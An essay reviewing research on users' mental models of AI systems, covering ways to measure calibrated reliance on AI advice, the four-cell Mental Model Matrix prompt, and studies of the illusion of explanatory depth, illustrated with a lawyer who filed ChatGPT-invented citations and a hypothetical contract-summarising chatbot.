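# Self-Explanation Prompts and Users' Mental Models of AI Systems

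## Mental models of AI systems and how calibrated reliance is measured

Users of an AI system have beliefs about how it works, what it can do and when it fails, which psychologists call a mental model. They use these beliefs to decide whether to follow the system's advice, so a wrong belief can lead to a wrong decision. Most researchers who want to correct these beliefs have tried giving users explanations. Another proposal is to give users a structured prompt that guides them in explaining the system to themselves.

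A wrong belief about an AI system can have legal consequences, as in a bankruptcy case reported by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A lawyer told the court that he had not known ChatGPT could produce citations to fake cases. The judge imposed a $5,500 sanction and ordered him and a senior attorney from his firm to attend a course on the dangers of AI. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and produces text, and it can write a convincing citation whether or not the case exists. The lawyer presumably knew how to look up a case but, by his own account, saw no reason to. Other courts have had the same problem. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case involving police testimony that ChatGPT had invented.

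Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The lawyer's error was overreliance, which is following wrong advice. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as a colleague would do if they read about the case and then threw out sound research because a chatbot had found it.

A self-explanation is one that users produce for themselves, while a supplied explanation is one that the AI system or its designers give them. Machine-learning papers also use "self-explanation" for a model's account of its own output, which from the user's side is a supplied explanation. A single study can use both senses. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues tested a game-playing agent that "explained itself" to 69 people, and they also gave those people a "self-explanation task" of writing down how they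 thought the agent worked.

### What a mental model contains

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, treat a mental model as a set of connected pieces of knowledge that a person can run in their head to predict what a system will do. A mental model can be wrong because a piece is missing, a piece does not belong, or the pieces are connected wrongly. Their example is an AI that diagnoses diabetes. If the AI takes account of the time of day, since meals change blood sugar, a user who does not know this is missing a piece and will predict some diagnoses wrongly. Another user might have the right pieces but connect them wrongly, by assuming that the AI reads blood glucose differently in diabetics and in healthy people when the training data held too few diabetics for it to learn to do so.

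Users need more than beliefs about the AI. *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) distinguishes beliefs about the task, about how the AI processes information, and about which things the human and the AI each do better. In its example, an engineer's AI system flags a fault in a factory because the temperature dropped suddenly and then rose slowly. She understands that the AI reacted to this pattern, but she knows the factory well enough to recognise the effect of somebody opening a window in winter. She also knows that her judgement is better than the system's in cases like this, so she dismisses the alert.

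Holstein and Satzger built the framework from existing theory and have not tested it, but it is useful for telling mistakes apart. The lawyer was mistaken about the AI, while someone who knows that chatbots invent citations may still overrate their own ability to spot them. Holstein and Satzger expect performance feedback to correct beliefs about what the user and the AI are each better at, since people judge their own performance poorly without it. If they are right, a prompt that only asks users to think about the AI may leave those beliefs unchanged.

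### Measuring a mental model

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do when given a task. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review by Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and colleagues, lists eleven such methods. The four most relevant here are prediction, diagramming, retrospection and written self-explanation.

In a prediction task, the user predicts either what the AI will output or whether it will be right. The task is quick and resembles deciding whether to accept advice. However, the two versions are not interchangeable. For example, a lawyer could correctly predict that a chatbot will answer with a list of citations without knowing which are real.

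The way researchers score predictions can also affect a study's results. To compare two versions of an agent's explanations, Hamid and colleagues asked participants for 17 predictions over three games of an expanded tic-tac-toe. When they marked each prediction right or wrong, the versions visibly differed on only one of the 17. They then scored each prediction by its "loss in value", which is the value the agent assigned to its own move minus the value it assigned to the move the participant had predicted. A near miss has a small loss, and a move the agent rated equally good has none. With this scoring, the versions differed on six predictions. On three of those, the newer explanations had misled people. They included the agent's five best moves from the previous turn, and participants kept choosing from that list after the game had changed.

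Schrills and Franke object that even a finely scored prediction does not show which belief produced an error. They propose building a mock AI from known rules, letting participants watch it work, and asking them to reconstruct the rules from a menu. The researcher can then count the correct and missing pieces and the correct connections. The paper does not test this procedure on participants. The procedure also requires knowing the system's rules, which researchers do not know for a neural network. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest the simpler method of interviewing people after they have made their predictions.

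In a diagramming task, the user draws the parts of a system and the links between them. A researcher can break the drawing into statements and compare them with an expert's. *Measures for explainable AI* gives an example for a car's cruise control, where the expert's explanation contains ten concepts, seven relations and six statements, such as that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. The share of these that a user reproduces suggests how complete the user's model is. This share does not account for false additions, so a user who gives all six statements and adds three wrong ones gets the same score as a user who adds none.

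In retrospection, users describe their reasoning after finishing a task, sometimes while watching a replay. The researcher can steer them towards failures, for instance by asking when the system might give a wrong answer. The method can produce rich material, but transcribing and analysing it takes a long time. It also relies on people to report their own understanding, which they tend to overestimate (psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth).

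In written self-explanation, users write down how the system works, and a researcher scores the text against a rubric. The text will miss knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. A more awkward problem for studies of self-explanation prompts is that writing an explanation can itself improve understanding, so the test alters what it is supposed to measure. Mueller and colleagues add that experiments tacitly lead participants to explain the system to themselves even without a prompt. Comparing users with and without a prompt may therefore understate the prompt's effect.

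The methods do not always give consistent results. *Measures for explainable AI* cites one study in which people who drew better diagrams were not better at prediction, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding it. Hoffman's group recommends using more than one method, which seems right, though it adds work to every study.

### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

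A questionnaire is much easier to run than any of these tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on calibrated reliance and found that 20 collected ratings, such as confidence, trust or usefulness. It concludes that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

On the satisfaction scale in *Measures for explainable AI*, users rate how far they agree that, from the explanation, they know how the software works. Their ratings show how well they feel they understand it, and Hoffman's group warns that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The group's trust scale includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If the AI makes mistakes, a user who strongly agrees with this statement scores high on trust because of a false belief.

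Trust can also differ from reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would show only how much advice people followed, not whether the advice was right.

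### Two ratios for reliance

To measure whether reliance is calibrated, researchers need to know what the user would have done alone. A user who agrees with a correct AI may have followed it, or may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have each participant answer, see the AI's advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases where the advice matches the first answer and calculate two ratios from the rest.

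- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

Both run from 0 to 1. Whatever relative AI reliance lacks of 1 is underreliance, and whatever relative self-reliance lacks of 1 is overreliance.

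Schemmer and colleagues measured both ratios in a study of 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was similar in the two groups (71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it). So was average trust on a seven-point scale (4.45 and 4.40), which means a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in AI reliance.

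Reporting only one of the ratios is risky, as a hypothetical example shows. A user's first answer differs from the AI's advice in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them and the user in 10. After an intervention meant to reduce overreliance, the user faces 30 more cases with the same split.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch | 16 | 12 |
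| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 4 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correctly held firm | 4 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 6 | 3 |
| | | | **Correct final answers** | **20** | **19** |

Relative self-reliance rises from 40% to 70%, and overreliance halves. But relative AI reliance falls from 80% to 60%, and the user's correct answers drop from 20 to 19, so less overreliance does not necessarily mean better calibration. Averaging the two ratios would hide this loss. The average rises from 60% to 65% because it gives the 10 cases where the AI was wrong as much weight as the 20 where it was right.

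A formula from Schoeffer and colleagues helps to show where the lost answer went. If a user cannot tell good advice from bad in a yes-or-no task, follows a share *A* of it, and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the expected share of correct answers is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

Before the intervention, the user followed the AI in 22 of the 30 cases and answered 20 correctly overall. Following it in 22 cases chosen at random would yield about 17.3 correct answers, so telling good advice from bad added about 2.7. Afterwards, the user followed the AI in 15 cases and answered 19 correctly overall, 4 more than the 15 expected from choosing at random. Getting better at telling good advice from bad added about 1.3 correct answers, but following less advice from an AI that was mostly right lost about 2.3. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly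 distinguishes between the loss from relying too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

The user made three fewer overreliance errors but four more underreliance errors. This is still an improvement if wrongly accepting an answer is more than 4/3 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, as is surely the case for a citation in a court filing.

Real interventions show the same pattern. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played "Devil's Advocate" and did not recommend an answer outright reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. The opposite trade-off is also possible. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than those that only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A combined score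 can also improve without evidence of better discernment. In the two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The ratios also have weaknesses. Asking for a first answer may anchor people to it, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, and many real decisions involve no separate first answer. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to find supporting cases has no initial list to compare with the chatbot's. The ratios also ignore cases where the user and the AI start out with the same wrong answer, which some papers count as overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues instead define overreliance as following a larger share of the AI's advice than is correct. Two studies that report overreliance may therefore have measured different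 things. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the evidence comes mostly from beginners.

### From a prompt to better reliance

Researchers have long assumed that better explanations lead to better mental models, and better mental models to better reliance. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, presented this as a hypothesis. They warned that even the link between how well people perform and how good their mental models are was "not to be taken for granted". The proposal to use self-explanation prompts needs a longer chain to hold, and a break at any step could leave reliance no better than before. For the lawyer, it would have had to go like this:

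1. **The prompt draws out an explanation.** One such prompt is the Mental Model Matrix, a four-cell form asking how the system works, how it fails, how to make it work and how users get confused. The lawyer writes that ChatGPT looks cases up in a legal database.
2. **He notices a gap.** He cannot say which database, or what happens when it holds no suitable case.
3. **He fills the gap correctly.** He finds out that the system can write a citation with no case behind it, and does not settle for another wrong story.
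4. **He predicts errors better.** He can say which of the chatbot's answers are likely to contain invented cases.
5. **He relies on it better.** He catches the invented cases before he files, and still uses the real ones.

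## The Mental Model Matrix: what a structured prompt asks of the user

A person completes the Mental Model Matrix by writing a few lines in each of its four cells. The layout and headings below come from *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Quotient*, a web page by ShadowBox, the small research and consulting firm that offers the form.

| | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | *How the system works:* what the AI does with the material it receives | *How the system fails:* which mistakes it makes, and when |
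| **User** | *How to make the system work:* what the user has to do to get a good result | *How the user gets confused:* mistakes in the user's own reading of the system |

The lawyer with the fake citations would put the idea that ChatGPT searches a legal database under *how the system works*. Correctly writing under *how the system fails* that ChatGPT can invent a case would have been enough to warn him. He could have written under *how to make the system work* that he has to look up every citation before using it. Taking a properly formatted citation as a sign that the case exists is an example of *how the user gets confused*.

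The matrix's rows separate the system from the user, and its columns separate capabilities from limitations. Separating the system's limitations from the user's is useful because they need different remedies. A developer can make a chatbot invent fewer citations, but a lawyer who trusts any correctly formatted citation will still believe the remaining fake ones.

The matrix has no cell for whether the user or the AI is better at a particular task, which Holstein and Satzger treat as a separate kind of belief.

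### From control rooms to AI systems

The four headings come from research in petrochemical plants. Joseph Borders, a cognitive psychologist at ShadowBox, studied the mental models of eight panel operators, who run a plant from its control room. He worked with the psychologist Gary Klein and with Ron Besuijen, who trains operators at Nova Chemicals. The Center for Operator Performance, whose members include BASF, BP and Chevron, sponsored the project.

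The three began with the usual definition of a mental model, a person's understanding of how something works. Borders writes in *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* that the field study challenged this definition. They replaced it with one with four parts: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds and confusions.

Besuijen's account of training operators suggests why the old definition was too narrow for a plant. In Chemical Processing's *ShadowBox KO’s Chemical Operator Skills Gaps*, he said he had traditionally used manuals and written procedures. But nobody can write a procedure for every situation, trouble in one system can affect another, and operators sometimes have little time to decide. An operator who knows only how the plant runs normally is badly prepared when something goes wrong.

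One heading has changed since the field study, from "Workarounds" to "how to make the system work". The new heading is broader and easier to answer badly. A user can write "type a question and press enter" under it instead of describing something they do because the system falls short, as the old heading required.

The matrix later joined AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quotient), a set of tools for AI systems that, despite its name, does not give anyone a score. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, lists AIQ among training methods and says it is meant to improve operators' understanding of the technology. An early description, ShadowBox's *AIQ*, lists developers, end users, trainers and policymakers as possible users. It proposes a cognitive tutorial, which is short training on how a system behaves and fails, along with scales for measuring how explainable a system is and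 a scorecard for rating how well a system explains itself. It does not include the matrix, but a later page from the firm presents the matrix alongside the tutorial and the scorecard.

That later page describes the matrix as a way to explore "your team's or users'" beliefs, so the expected reader is a manager or developer who wants to know what other people think. In 2024 Borders, Klein and Besuijen published a journal article on what the matrix implies for system design and training, which are also jobs for someone other than the user. Having users fill in the form to correct their own beliefs is a somewhat different use. A developer can see which entries on a completed form are wrong, but a user working alone can check the entries only against their own beliefs.

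ShadowBox's first stated goal for its AI services is to increase the adoption rate of AI systems, and the page opens with a concern about underreliance, namely that people reject expensive tools. ShadowBox also wants users to place "appropriate trust" in AI, but this can conflict with increasing adoption. If a system is often wrong, a better mental model should lead people to use it less.

### An example: a chatbot that summarises contracts

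Suppose a procurement manager uses a chatbot to summarise supplier contracts. She fills in the matrix from memory, then tests the chatbot and revises her answers.

| Cell | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | It reads the whole contract and picks out the main terms. | It summarises the typed text in the file. It skips scanned pages. |
| How the system fails | It sometimes gets things wrong. | It misses changes that a scanned schedule makes to the main contract. It also left out a renewal clause, and I don't know why. |
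| How to make the system work | Upload the file and ask for a summary. | Convert scanned pages to text first. Ask about notice, renewal and liability by name, then read those clauses. |
| How the user gets confused | (blank) | I took a tidy summary for a complete one. If it didn't mention a term, I assumed the contract had no such term. |

Two of her initial answers are visibly weak. She left one cell blank, and "it sometimes gets things wrong" is true of every system and doesn't help her decide which summaries to check. Her answer about uploading the file is correct but only repeats the instructions on the screen. The first entry is the dangerous one because it is clear, specific and false, and nothing on the form gives her a reason to doubt it.

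The vague entry about failures bothers her enough to run a test. She picks five old contracts she negotiated herself. Before reading the summaries, she writes down each contract's notice period, renewal terms and liability cap, which gives her 15 facts to compare. The summaries are right on 12. Two summaries give a notice period of 30 days when the supplier is entitled to 90, and one omits the automatic renewal.

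In both contracts where the summary gave the wrong notice period, the main text says 30 days and a scanned schedule at the back raises this to 90. The manager suspects the scan is the problem. She replaces one of the scanned schedules with a typed copy and uploads the contract again, and this time the summary says 90 days. The same change to the other contract gives the same result. If she had stopped at the two wrong numbers, she might have replaced her first false belief with another, that the chatbot was bad with figures.

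The renewal clause missing from the summary was in typed text, so the scans do not explain the omission. When she asks about renewal directly, the chatbot finds the clause. She never learns why the summary left it out, and she notes this in her revised entry.

It is hard to say how much the matrix contributed to this. The weak cells gave her a reason to look, but she found the false entry by comparing the summaries with contracts she already knew. If she had written "it is very reliable" under *how the system fails*, she would probably not have run the test. Five contracts is also a small sample. If another kind of error affected one contract in 20, a random sample of five would contain no example of it about 77% of the time.

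### What the other three cells add

An ordinary explanation of how an AI system works fills only one of the matrix's four cells. Mueller and colleagues say a good mental model also helps a user understand the system's limits and when it stops working. The procurement manager could have read an accurate account of how an LLM is trained without learning anything about scanned schedules.

Some evidence suggests that knowing how a system works can make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that they had set up to make occasional ungrammatical suggestions. Participants first received a description of the assistant meant to induce either a functional mental model, of what it does, or a structural one, of how it works. People in the structural group showed a better understanding of the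 system and judged it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

Perhaps understanding the assistant made these participants more comfortable with it, and so less inclined to check its suggestions. The study was small, covered one task, and gave participants an explanation instead of having them write their own, so it does not show what effect the matrix would have. But it is evidence against a prompt that covers only how the system works.

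Another weakness of that cell is that people can answer it in very different ways. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) and found that some dealt with analogies or with views of the AI as human-like, which the functional and structural categories did not cover. The procurement manager might have written that the chatbot reads a contract "like a junior colleague". That sounds like an explanation but falsely implies that the chatbot turns to the scanned pages at the back, as a colleague would. The *how the system fails* cell could expose the problem if it led her to ask where the comparison stops being accurate, but the form does not include that instruction.

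### Other sets of questions

Google PAIR, the company's People + AI Research group, covers mental models in a chapter of its *People + AI Guidebook*. The chapter is for product teams, and an accompanying worksheet has exercises on the same material. Teams begin with four questions about their users:

- Which task does the user want to get done?
- Which beliefs about other products or methods might the user apply to this one?
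- What steps do novices currently follow to do the task?
- How much do those steps vary between users?

The guidebook's example is an AI product that labels email. People who label their own messages read each one and think about what it means, so they may assume that the AI does the same. They may be surprised that it also uses the length of the message or the time of day.

These questions deal with where a false belief comes from, which the matrix does not. They might have led a designer to the procurement manager's mistake. The manager reads contracts in full, including the schedules, so she would expect the chatbot to do so too. Users could also answer the second and third questions themselves, with small changes to the wording.

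Later in the chapter, Google PAIR gives teams a message to complete for new users, with spaces for what the product is, how it helps, what it cannot yet do and how users can help improve it. The team supplies the explanation, so its accuracy depends on them, and they should know the product better than a new user does. But the message has only one space for limitations and none for the ways users get confused. The guidebook also advises teams to explain the benefit, not the technology. A team following this advice could leave out scanned pages unless someone thought to list them as a limitation.

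ShadowBox uses another set of questions to draw out what experienced plant staff know. Interviewers ask, for example, whether the person can remember a time when a certain type of incident challenged their skills, or when those skills made a difference. Borders told Chemical Processing that most experts can recall one or two incidents, but people with less experience can find it difficult. His team sometimes works through a scenario with people instead, which can bring back memories.

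Asking a chatbot user "when did it last mislead you?" would probably produce a more concrete answer than asking how it fails. The procurement manager could hardly have replied that it sometimes gets things wrong. But new users and people who have never caught an error have no incidents to recall. The lawyer might honestly have answered that ChatGPT had never misled him. For these users, a made-up case to work through may be more useful than a question about the past or an empty cell.

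### How to catch a false entry

A false entry is harder to notice than a blank cell, because it looks the same as a true one and the person who wrote it believes it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give an example involving coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that the version-control program Git should leave out. A programmer who mistakenly believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. That programmer could easily complete the first cell without noticing the mistake.

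Users may leave a cell blank even when they know something relevant, because people cannot put everything they know into words, although Hoffman and colleagues note that guided reflection helps. An experienced user might correctly distrust some summaries without being able to explain what made them suspicious. Anyone interpreting the matrix therefore needs to ask further questions about the empty cells as well as check the filled ones.

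One way to check a user's explanation is to compare it with an expert's, as Klein describes in his 2020 list of tools. As he words it, the score is the percentage of the concepts, relations and propositions in the user's explanation that also appear in the expert's. In the cruise-control example, the score was instead the percentage of the expert's statements that the user reproduced. The choice matters because users can both leave parts of the form blank and make false entries.

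The procurement manager's first answers amount to four statements: the chatbot reads the whole contract, it picks out the main terms, it sometimes makes mistakes, and she has to upload the file. Three are true. If an expert's key has ten statements, including those three, she scores 75% under Klein's wording, because three of her four statements are in the key, and 30% under the other method, because she has produced three of the expert's ten. A false entry lowers only the first score and her blank cell lowers only the second, so anyone marking a matrix should report both. Neither score reflects how much harm a mistake could do, and her one false statement matters more than several of the missing ones.

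An expert can also read the answers and ask about them. *Understanding Is a Process* gives the example of a novice mechanic who draws an engine's layout and thinks aloud through a repair. With an expert's help, a researcher can tell whether the novice doesn't know the layout or the repair. The right expert is less obvious for a contract chatbot. Someone in IT may know that it skips scanned pages, and a lawyer will know that a schedule can override the main text, but the manager needed both facts to understand her error. She could ask the chatbot how it works, but she would have to check that answer too.

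Users can test the system without an expert, but only on cases where they already know the right answer or can look it up, and the tests reveal only the errors those cases trigger. For some users, this would take very little effort. The lawyer, for example, could have asked ChatGPT for five citations and looked up each one.

Even a matrix that someone has checked will eventually become outdated. *Understanding Is a Process* describes mental models as unstable and often incomplete, especially models of things that keep changing. If an update lets the chatbot read scanned pages, the manager's revised entry becomes false, and she will waste time converting pages until she tests the chatbot again.

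### What evidence exists for the matrix

There appears to be no published controlled test of whether completing the matrix changes how people rely on an AI system. ShadowBox says the form can identify gaps in understanding, but its page gives no results.

The field study gives some reason to think that the four headings describe what plant operators know, or need to know, about their systems, but it does not show that writing under those headings improves anyone's understanding. Eight people is a reasonable number for developing an idea through fieldwork, but too few to show how well it applies elsewhere. Panel operators also differ from most chatbot users. Their employers train them on one plant, and a trainer such as Besuijen can correct them when they misunderstand it, while many chatbot users have no training and nobody to correct them.

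A useful experiment would compare at least four groups: people who complete the matrix, people who answer one open question about how the system works, people who complete the matrix and then check it against an answer key, and people who do none of these. All four groups would then predict the AI's errors and make decisions with its advice, so researchers could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The open-question group is needed because any writing about the system might help.

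The researchers should not use the matrix to measure the outcome. People who have practised with the four headings will probably fill them in better next time, whether or not they understand the AI any better. The choice of another measure would affect what the study could show because, as Sanchez and colleagues point out, interviews, drawings and prediction tests rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is.

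The comparison between the checked and unchecked forms would probably be the most informative. The procurement manager learned about the scanned pages from five contracts and a list of facts she had written down beforehand. She might have learned just as much from that exercise without the form. A fifth group that tests the system without completing the matrix would show whether the four cells add anything to the checking.

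## Why trying to explain a system exposes gaps in understanding

The procurement manager tested her chatbot because one of her own answers looked vague to her. A self-explanation prompt depends on users noticing such problems, since they otherwise have little reason to check their answers. Since 2002, psychologists have studied how people notice gaps in their understanding, mostly using household objects. When people try to explain how a zipper works, they tend to find it harder than they expected, and afterwards they rate their understanding lower. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil ran the first experiments on this overconfidence, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, at Yale.

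### Rozenblit and Keil's procedure

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the main steps of the experiments that Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale for rating their understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener.
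3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, in which each step had to lead to the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

Participants rated their understanding again after writing the explanation, after answering the question and after reading the expert's account.

People rated their own understanding lower after writing explanations. In Rozenblit and Keil's second and third studies, ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.49). If ratings are normally distributed, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 31st percentile of the original ratings. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale undergraduates, but researchers have since reported this illusion of explanatory depth in children and experts, and for topics ranging from household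 devices to government policies.

The Mental Model Matrix includes only the third of these steps, and the procurement manager's case suggests what is lost by omitting the others. She might have rated her understanding of how the chatbot summarises a contract at five out of seven. She had no difficulty writing "it reads the whole contract and picks out the main terms", so she might well have given herself five again. A diagnostic question would have tested her understanding more closely, for example by asking which number the summary will give if the main text of a contract says 30 days and a scanned schedule says 90. She would presumably have answered 90, and an expert's account would then have shown her that she was wrong.

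Psychologists do not agree on why people overestimate their understanding. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, list several possible reasons. People may think about an object's visible parts and forget the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works. They may also confuse access to knowledge with having it, for instance because they can look it up on their phones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that being able to question an AI could have the same effect. A chatbot will also answer questions about itself, so its users could easily mistake being able to ask how it works for understanding it.

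Attention may matter too. Gaviria and Corredor had 255 students rate how well they understood events in their country's history. Giving some of them a harder memory task and less time did not in itself increase the illusion. But in an exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks overestimated their understanding more. People who try a new AI tool while busy may therefore misjudge how well they understand it, though an exploratory result is weak support for that.

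### Which gaps a prompt is likely to expose

Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion of understanding is larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), narratives (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe it as absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and narratives. People who can cook pasta generally know that they can, and they find no unexpected gaps in their knowledge when they write down the steps.

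If the same is true of AI systems, some of the four cells of the matrix will expose gaps better than others. *How the system works* requires users to explain a mechanism, so it should shake their confidence the most. *How to make the system work* requires them to describe a procedure. The lawyer with the fake citations could have described accurately how to get a list of cases out of ChatGPT, and he might then have felt that he knew the system well.

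Users can also answer a question about how a system works by explaining how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, and explaining short-range radio waves would not help them. A user could read the first heading of the matrix the same way and write instructions. A narrower question, such as what happens between typing a request for cases and seeing a citation, would be harder to answer with instructions.

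The illusion of understanding may be smaller with AI systems than with zippers. Rozenblit and Keil found that it was most robust where people could see the mechanism, and a chatbot's users see only text. Someone who first rates their understanding at two out of seven also can't lower that rating much after trying to explain the system. Training may also matter. Gaviria and Corredor cite research by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics such as Wi-Fi. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a prompt to explain one might surprise IT staff more than lawyers.

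### How much of the fall comes from explaining

In the usual procedure, people rate their understanding a second time only for the things they have explained. Meyers and colleagues ran three experiments with online workers to test whether explaining one thing would also lower people's ratings of their understanding of another. Their results suggest that something other than explaining causes part of the drop in ratings.

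In the first study, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the other five, so people who had tried to explain a zipper also rated their understanding of helicopters lower. The researchers found no sign that a device's similarity to the explained one affected the drop.

The second experiment, with 327 people, added a group who copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell too, by about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained something. Without such a group, researchers could attribute to explaining a fall that comes partly from answering the same question twice. The fall in the copying group was small (*d* = 0.10), and earlier studies with comparison groups had usually found none.

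Explaining still had an effect beyond this, but the evidence is uneven. Compared with copying, explaining clearly lowered people's ratings of the devices they had not explained (p < .001). For the device they had explained, the result was barely significant (p = .046) on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. The more common two-tailed test would give about .09. The second comparison is noisier, though, because it uses one rating per person instead of five.

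In their third experiment, Meyers and colleagues mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The 264 participants again generally lowered their ratings of their own understanding, including for topics they hadn't explained, so explaining how a zipper works made people less sure how snow forms. But people who explained how a speedometer works or how snow forms felt they understood that item better afterward, while still lowering their ratings of everything else.

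A self-explanation prompt could backfire in the same way. Users who find an explanation easy to write may become more confident in it, whether or not it is true. The procurement manager found her false entry the easiest of the four to write.

The two ratings may also measure different things. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argue that people draw on different kinds of knowledge for each. If so, someone who gives themselves a five and then a three may have been right both times, first about their general grasp of a zipper and then about their ability to explain it. Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this in their second and third experiments by telling participants from the start to consider whether they could explain the causal chain. Ratings fell anyway, so a change in the meaning of "understanding" is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

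A prompt to explain may not produce an explanation at all. In the third experiment by Meyers and colleagues, the results cover 119 people who had to explain something and 145 who only had to copy. The researchers acknowledge that such an imbalance suggests some people dropped out when they saw the task, although a gap of this size could also be chance. Employees in a training session cannot drop out as easily, but they can avoid explaining by writing only that the system "sometimes gets things wrong".

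Meyers and colleagues did not measure how long the doubt lasts, but they guess that it is short-lived. They also point out that participants had rated every item before they explained anything, so a failed explanation might not make people more modest about a subject that comes up only afterwards. Filling in a matrix might therefore not change how someone later uses a new chatbot feature.

### Reflecting without writing an explanation

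If the only aim is to make people doubt their understanding, they may not need to write anything. In *Reflecting on explanatory ability*, Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016) had people think briefly about how well they could explain something in a step-by-step, causally connected way. Someone about to use a chatbot for legal research might ask themselves, "How well could I explain, step by step, how this finds a case?"

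In nine experiments, this kind of reflection substantially reduced how much people overestimated their understanding. For complex objects, it worked nearly as well as writing a full explanation and was 20 times faster. It was less effective than a full explanation for simple objects, but this limitation should not matter for AI systems, which are complex.

Johnson and colleagues think that reflection works partly because it makes people consider how complicated the object is. They tested whether participants were silently composing an explanation and concluded that they were not. They also ruled out that participants just became more cautious about everything. This last result seems to conflict with the later finding by Meyers and colleagues that ratings fall for unrelated things as well. Perhaps reflection is more selective than writing an explanation, but the two sets of experiments differed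 in too many ways to tell.

Meyers and colleagues suggest that the effect of reflection in the 2016 result may come largely from giving two ratings. This seems unlikely to account for all of it. In their second experiment, ratings fell only about half as much among people who explained nothing as among those who explained something, whereas reflection came close to the full effect. It is also hard to see why rating twice would have a larger effect for complex objects. Still, the objection is a good reason to include a group that only rates twice in any test of a reflection prompt for AI users.

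People may not even need to reflect on how a device works to notice gaps in their understanding of it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports that people rated their understanding of a device lower after seeing its inner parts or answering quiz questions about its mechanism, without having explained anything.

A 15-second question is much easier to fit into a working day than a four-cell form, and people could answer it before every important task. But it leaves no written answer to check. If the lawyer had written that ChatGPT looks cases up in a legal database, a colleague could have corrected him. Reflection alone might have made him less sure of himself without changing that belief.

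### Whether noticing a gap changes other judgements

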